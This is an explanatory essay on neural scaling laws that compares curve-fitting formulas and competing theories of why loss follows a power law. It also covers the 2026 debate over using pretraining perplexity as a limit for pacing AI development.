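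Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network predicted the accuracies in the rest of the run with an average error of 2.04 percentage points. The usual method, an S-shaped logistic curve that converts a model's average loss into an accuracy, had an error of 3.29 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss. Their network also worked for a family of models that was not in its training data. On 13 tests left out of its training, it did better than logistic curves fitted to those tests.

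But the network received the earlier accuracies of the run it was predicting, and the logistic curve did not. A version of the network that received only those accuracies, and no information about the loss, still beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten groups of tests that Hu and colleagues list. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having data from the start of the run rather than from avoiding a formula. Because the method uses that data, it cannot predict a large network's accuracy before training starts, which is what developers most want from a scaling curve. Hu and colleagues did not compare the method with broken laws.

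A learned predictor can also fail to anticipate breaks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained a network on invented scaling curves, many of them with breaks, so that it would give a range of likely continuations for a real one. When a curve was falling, they always had the network predict from a point after the last break. They reasoned that before an unexpected break "almost anything could happen", and that allowing for it would make every forecast uselessly vague. The network therefore learned that falling curves do not break again. Given the runs up to 10⁵ in the example above, nothing in its training would lead it to widen its range to allow for the break at 10⁶. They trained it to predict a change only when a curve was rising, because real rising curves usually turn down again.

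### Do new formulas win mainly in their authors' tests?

In 2022 the broken law beat a formula by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues on curves that Alabdulmohsin's group had collected. In 2026 the broken law was best in none of Bryant and Liu's 18 comparisons, and Bryant and Liu's own formula was later beaten too.

In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained language models on many passes through the same text. They compared formulas based on three earlier laws, including Bryant and Liu's. The formula they had adopted, which extends a law by Justin Lovelace and colleagues, gave the smallest errors on their own runs and on a set published by other researchers. They were studying ensembles, which are groups of networks whose predictions are averaged. This test was not neutral either, because they had developed the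 extra term for ensembles with Lovelace's law in mind before adding it to the other two.

So a new formula usually performs best in the paper that introduces it, partly because the comparison often puts other formulas at a disadvantage, such as by giving them only one input or applying them to a kind of task they were not made for. Researchers also have little reason to publish a formula that performs worse than existing ones. Outsiders cannot easily check the results, because most of the papers Li and colleagues surveyed left out details needed to reproduce the fits.

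The results still have value despite this pattern. Bryant and Liu's formula did best on all five collections that other researchers had published. One of these came with Farseer, a nine-parameter formula developed on those same runs. When Bryant and Liu used the smaller runs to predict the seven largest, which took 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computation, their formula did at least as well as Farseer. The break that Großmann and colleagues found is also useful evidence, because they had no new formula to defend.

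In most of these tests, the held-out runs already existed when the researchers designed their formulas, so they could have seen the curves even though they did not use them to set the parameters. A stricter test is to make the forecast before training the networks. Baron and colleagues came close to this when they used their fitted formula to choose new training runs with up to 12 times as much computation as the earlier ones. The losses followed the forecast for ensembles, but for single networks they drifted above it as the runs grew, perhaps because those forecasts involved much larger networks or many more repetitions of the text than any run in the fit.

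They also found that a term in a formula can reflect something other than what its name suggests. Lovelace's law includes a penalty for overfitting. For a text of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the law predicted that the best achievable loss would start to rise once training used more than a modest amount of computation. Baron and colleagues traced this rise partly to a training setting that Lovelace and colleagues had kept fixed at every scale. Adjusting the setting postponed the rise, and adding ensembles removed it. The penalty had fitted the runs well, but it partly reflected a poorly chosen setting.

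### Epicycles and breaks

With enough breaks, a scaling formula is as flexible as a stack of epicycles, and we learn just as little about the cause from a close fit. The legend that astronomers kept adding epicycles describes scaling research better than it describes astronomy. The simplest power law has two constants, adding a floor makes three, and one break makes six. Bryant and Liu fit eight constants, and Baron and colleagues fit fourteen. Some of these constants were added to handle more inputs, which grew from one to four, rather than to patch the formula.

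The comparison fails because researchers use the flexibility differently. Someone who builds a square orbit out of circles knows the whole path beforehand, so they make no prediction that could fail. Caballero and colleagues predicted results at larger scales, in one case more than 100,000 times beyond the fitted data, and most of their forecasts were good. They usually needed only one break, which limits the shapes the curve can take. In that respect the curve is closer to Ptolemy's model of Mars, which could have failed, than to an unlimited stack of circles.

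Ptolemy's successors also had the advantage that Mars keeps returning to nearly the same positions, whereas a scaling curve never returns to an earlier point. Even if a formula has held over the last hundredfold increase in scale, the curve may still break in the next one. Developers can find such a break by training networks close to the scale they care about, but they use a formula to avoid that expense.

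## Competing explanations of the scaling power law

A theory of why loss follows a power law might let developers predict, without training a very large network, where the curve will next break. Researchers have proposed several such theories, but most can produce the same curve, so choosing between them requires evidence other than the fit.

### The exponents to explain

The Chinchilla law has one exponent for the number of parameters and one for the amount of text. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* gives the original values as about 0.34 and 0.28. When other researchers refitted the same runs in 2024, they got 0.35 and 0.37.

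Some earlier exponents were much smaller, partly because researchers had left out the floor. On logarithmic axes, a power law with floor *a* and exponent *c* has a slope of −*c*(*y* − *a*)/*y* at loss *y*. If only a third of the loss lies above the floor, an exponent of 0.34 looks like 0.11. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its real size. A theory can therefore seem to succeed or fail because of how researchers fitted the curve.

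### Fitting a surface

A photograph is a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. Real photographs fill very little of that space, because neighbouring pixels are usually alike. They lie near a curved surface with a much smaller number of dimensions, *d*. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network with *N* parameters divides this surface into about *N* patches and fits a simple function on each.

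Covering a *d*-dimensional surface with patches of width *s* takes about *s*^(−*d*) of them, so *s* is about *N*^(−1/*d*). If the network fits a straight piece to each patch, its error comes from the curvature it ignores, which grows as *s*². The squared error grows as *s*⁴, and therefore

loss above the floor ∝ *N*^(−4/*d*).

An exponent of 1/3 would require *d* = 12. Halving the width of the patches would then take 4,096 (2¹²) times as many parameters.

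Researchers can test this by measuring the dimension separately. Sharma and Kaplan did so with small networks trained to imitate other networks whose inputs they controlled, and the exponents followed 4/*d*. The prediction is weaker for natural data because, as Brill (2024) notes in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, the loss can fall faster if the function being learned is unusually simple. Only an exponent below 4/*d* would therefore refute the theory, so a measured dimension of 40 would be compatible with an exponent of 1/3, even though 4/*d* is 0.1.

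### The spectrum of the data

Statisticians can break a data set down into independent patterns of variation and rank them by strength. In photographs, the strongest patterns are broad areas of light and dark, and the weakest are fine textures. The ranked strengths are called the spectrum, which roughly follows a power law in natural images.

Suppose that the strength of the *j*-th pattern is proportional to *j*^(−1−β), and that a network with *N* parameters captures the first *N* patterns. The loss that remains is the sum of the rest:

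Σ *j*^(−1−β) over *j* > *N* ≈ *N*^(−β)/β.

In 2022 Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully derived a scaling law of this kind for networks with random features. Such a network computes its features, the internal quantities it derives from the data, with fixed random weights and learns only how to combine them. Its loss still follows a power law, even though the features themselves are never learned.

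Because the spectrum can be measured, this theory predicts both the exponent and where the scaling law should end, which is where the spectrum stops following a power law. But the derivation is for simple networks trained to minimize squared error, and language models are neither simple nor trained that way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the theory a mechanism rather than a universal theorem for language models.

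### Skills in order of frequency

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns separate skills, which they called quanta, starting with the most useful. It would learn to close a quotation mark early and to name the capital of a small country late. If the *k*-th skill is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−1−α), and the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to *N*, the unlearned skills add up to a loss proportional to *N*^(−α). This is the same sum as in the spectrum explanation, with skills in place of patterns.

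The theory also links the exponent for network size to the one for data. Suppose a network must see a skill used a fixed number of times to learn it. In *D* examples, the *n*-th skill appears about *D*·*n*^(−1−α) times, so the number of skills learned grows as *D*^(1/(1+α)) and the loss falls as

*D*^(−α/(1+α)).

The original Chinchilla analysis fitted an exponent of 0.34 for parameters. From that, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.25 for text, close to the fitted 0.28. A later analysis of the same runs fitted 0.35 for parameters, which gives a prediction of 0.26 for text, but the fitted value is 0.37. Whether the theory fits these runs therefore depends on which analysis is right.

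*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory accurately predicts the exponent for network size but usually underestimates the one for the number of training steps. This may be because the theory assumes that a skill half as common takes twice as long to learn, which is true only for the simplest training method.

The most direct test would be to find the skills and watch the network acquire them one at a time. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers can identify the skills only afterwards, and that what they find is often not something a person would recognize as a skill. The theory also treats skills as independent, although some plainly build on others.

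### Percolation

None of this explains why skills should follow a power law. Brill looks for the answer in percolation theory, which studies how random links join points into clusters. The points are possible inputs on a grid, and two neighbours are linked if the same rule works for both. When links are rare, the clusters are small and separate, and each is a skill. Above a certain density of links, one cluster dominates and the neural network has a single surface to fit, as in the surface theory.

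At the threshold between them, in six or more dimensions, the number of clusters of size *s* falls as *s*^(−5/2). Brill concludes that the size of the *k*-th largest cluster falls as *k*^(−2). This makes α equal to 1 and the data exponent ½, which is higher than both Chinchilla values.

This derivation also appears to contain a mistake. Brill ranks clusters by the share of points that lie in clusters of a given size or larger, which counts a big cluster once for every point in it. If each cluster is counted once, the size of the *k*-th largest cluster falls as *k*^(−2/3). Most points would then lie in small clusters, so learning the largest ones would hardly reduce the loss. The mistake does not affect the argument for a single surface above the threshold.

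A researcher could test the theory by making the tasks in a data set more alike and checking whether the exponent moves from one regime to the other. Brill tested the formulas on toy data generated from percolation simulations, and such a test cannot show that natural data have this structure.

### More features than dimensions

A language model represents each word as a vector, a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the model's width. Many models have widths of at most a few thousand, but vocabularies of more than 50,000 words and pieces of words. Only *m* vectors can be at right angles to one another in *m* dimensions, so the model has to drop most features or let their vectors overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

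The typical overlap between two features' arrows follows from geometry. Each arrow has length 1, so the squares of its *m* components add up to 1 and average 1/*m*. If one axis points along another feature's arrow, the component on that axis is the overlap between the two, so the squared overlap also averages 1/*m*. At a width of 1,000, a typical overlap is about 0.03, and an active feature adds a false signal of that size to the others. The resulting loss is proportional to the square of the false signal, so it falls as 1/*m*.

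In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied this in small networks that compressed a long list of features into *m* numbers and tried to recover it. A training setting controlled how much the arrows overlapped. With little superposition, the networks kept the most common features and dropped the rest. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, with the exponent that the skills theory predicts. With strong superposition, the exponent was close to 1 for three very different distributions of frequencies. It rose above 1 only when rare features were much rarer than rare words are in natural language.

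The researchers then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The loss fell as width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04, and the squared overlaps in the models' output layers fell roughly as 1/*m*.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than they look, because arrows in random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so an untrained model would pass the same test. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that these measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what in the network as a whole makes the loss fall. A better test would change the overlap while keeping the width fixed. Liu and colleagues did this in their toy networks and found that stronger superposition gave a lower loss, but they did not run the test in language models.

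Width also tends to grow together with depth, the number of layers, so a fit to width alone mixes the two. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate them:

*L* = *c*_m/*m* + *c*_ℓ/ℓ + *c*_τ/τ^(1/3) + *L*₀.

Here ℓ is the depth, and the second term is based on the assumption that layers reduce errors by averaging many similar estimates. τ is training time, weighted by the learning rate. Its exponent of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, because softmax slows learning as predictions become confident. The number of parameters *N* is about 12*m*²ℓ, so if the width *m* and depth grow in proportion, the first two terms both fall as *N*^(−1/3).

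Liu left the exponents free and fitted the formula to about 200 of the best Chinchilla runs. The exponents came out as 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for the amount of text, which stood in for training time. The width exponent agrees well with the theory, but the depth exponent is too uncertain to test it closely. The text exponent is three standard errors below 1/3, perhaps because text and training time are not exactly proportional.

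### Four routes to one curve

All these theories can give the loss an exponent of 1/3 for network size:

| Explanation | What gives an exponent of 1/3 | What else to measure | Where the law should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 12 dimensions | Dimension of the data | Patches as small as the finest detail |
| Spectrum | Strengths falling as *j*^(−4/3) | The spectrum | End of the spectrum's power-law part |
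| Skills | Frequencies falling as *k*^(−4/3) | Order and timing of separate skills | No skills left to learn |
| Superposition and averaging | Width and depth growing in proportion | Effect of overlap at a fixed width | Width close to the number of features |

Percolation has no separate row in the table because it leads to either the skills theory or the surface theory. A developer cannot tell from the loss alone which theory in the table is right, much as an astronomer could not tell from the Sun's positions alone whether the Sun moved on an eccentric or an epicycle.

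Loss measurements can leave parts of even a single theory undetermined. In the language models used to fit the Farseer formula, width and depth always grow in exact proportion. The width term *c*_m/*m* and the depth term *c*_ℓ/ℓ are therefore proportional to each other, and Liu and Gore acknowledge that no number of Farseer runs can determine how much each contributes to the loss. Training a few unusually wide or deep models would separate the two contributions.

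### Does the data set the exponent?

In the surface, spectrum and skills theories, the exponent comes from the data. Liu and Gore argue that in modern language models it comes from the architecture, and that the data affect only the coefficients. Researchers can test these claims by changing the data and measuring whether the exponent changes.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the next point in random walks among about 8,000 points joined by some 53,000 random links. Neither the links nor the walks contain a power law, but the loss followed one, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential curves fitted worse, with squared errors about 7 and 24 times as large.

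So a power law in the loss can arise without one in the data. Simple counting does not explain the exponent for dataset size either. Estimating the walker's transition probabilities by counting its moves would give a sampling error proportional to 1/*D*, but the network's loss fell more slowly than that as the data grew.

The researchers also trained two-layer transformers on real text and on increasingly simple imitations of it, down to sequences in which each word depends only on the one before. The exponent for data stayed near 0.5, but the exponent for parameters changed steadily as the text became simpler. This change counts against Liu and Gore's claim that the data do not affect the exponents, and 0.5 also differs from their value of 1/3. But the networks were very shallow, and Liu and Gore expect their formula to hold only for large, well-trained models.

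Both sides may be right about different stages of training. By Liu and Gore's account, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19 for data. This matches language models early in training, but later the exponent is closer to 1/3. They suggest that the data control the exponent while a model's predictions are uncertain, and that softmax controls it once the predictions become confident. If so, the slope should change as the predictions become more confident, which researchers can check during training. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) offers some support for separate regimes, because the training exponent in its toy model depends on the data's statistics when there is no superposition.

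### What loss leaves out

Random features also raise doubt about what a falling loss means. Suppose a large network were trained on meaningless sequences with the same spectrum as natural data. If the spectrum is enough to produce the power law, the loss would fall just as smoothly, but the network would learn nothing that anyone would call intelligence. The shape of a scaling curve would then not be evidence that a network is learning to reason.

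Loss on real text is still informative despite this argument. A model has to follow a correct proof to predict its last line, whatever the shape of the model's scaling curve. But loss is an average over all words, and predicting most words doesn't require this ability, so a model could acquire an important skill without visibly changing the curve. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a hard problem, and that a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The average loss falls by ln(99)/10,000, or less than 0.0005, while typical losses are around 2.

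Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%.

The largest omission is training that comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The loss on a scaling curve usually comes from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Developers use it to teach models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but their scores for overall capability were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A model's loss can be a poor guide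 to what it does not measure, just as Ptolemy's model of the Moon gave good longitudes but bad distances.

This became a policy question in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He therefore proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress and a basis for safety standards. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below certain perplexities until they could understand and monitor their models better.

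Jared Kaplan, co-author of the surface theory and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity alone would also push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning.

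Developers could also game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, and note that Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining.

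### Forecasts without a mechanism

Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. According to Liu, it accurately predicted the model's performance using a power law fitted to models trained with at most 1/10,000 as much computation. Lorica adds that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many tests of ability have become obsolete, and that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

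A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger training run needs an accurate forecast more than an explanation, just as an almanac maker needed the planets' longitudes. Such forecasts work best when the larger run uses the same methods as the smaller ones. When the methods have to change, the competing theories can support conflicting choices.

One such change is training on the same text more than once. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains that, on the skills theory, repeating text supplies no new examples of rare skills, so developers need more text. Liu and Gore think that once a text collection is large and varied enough, the number of training steps is what matters, so developers may be able to reuse the collection. Scaling curves from single-pass training cannot settle which view is right, because every extra step in those runs also adds new text.
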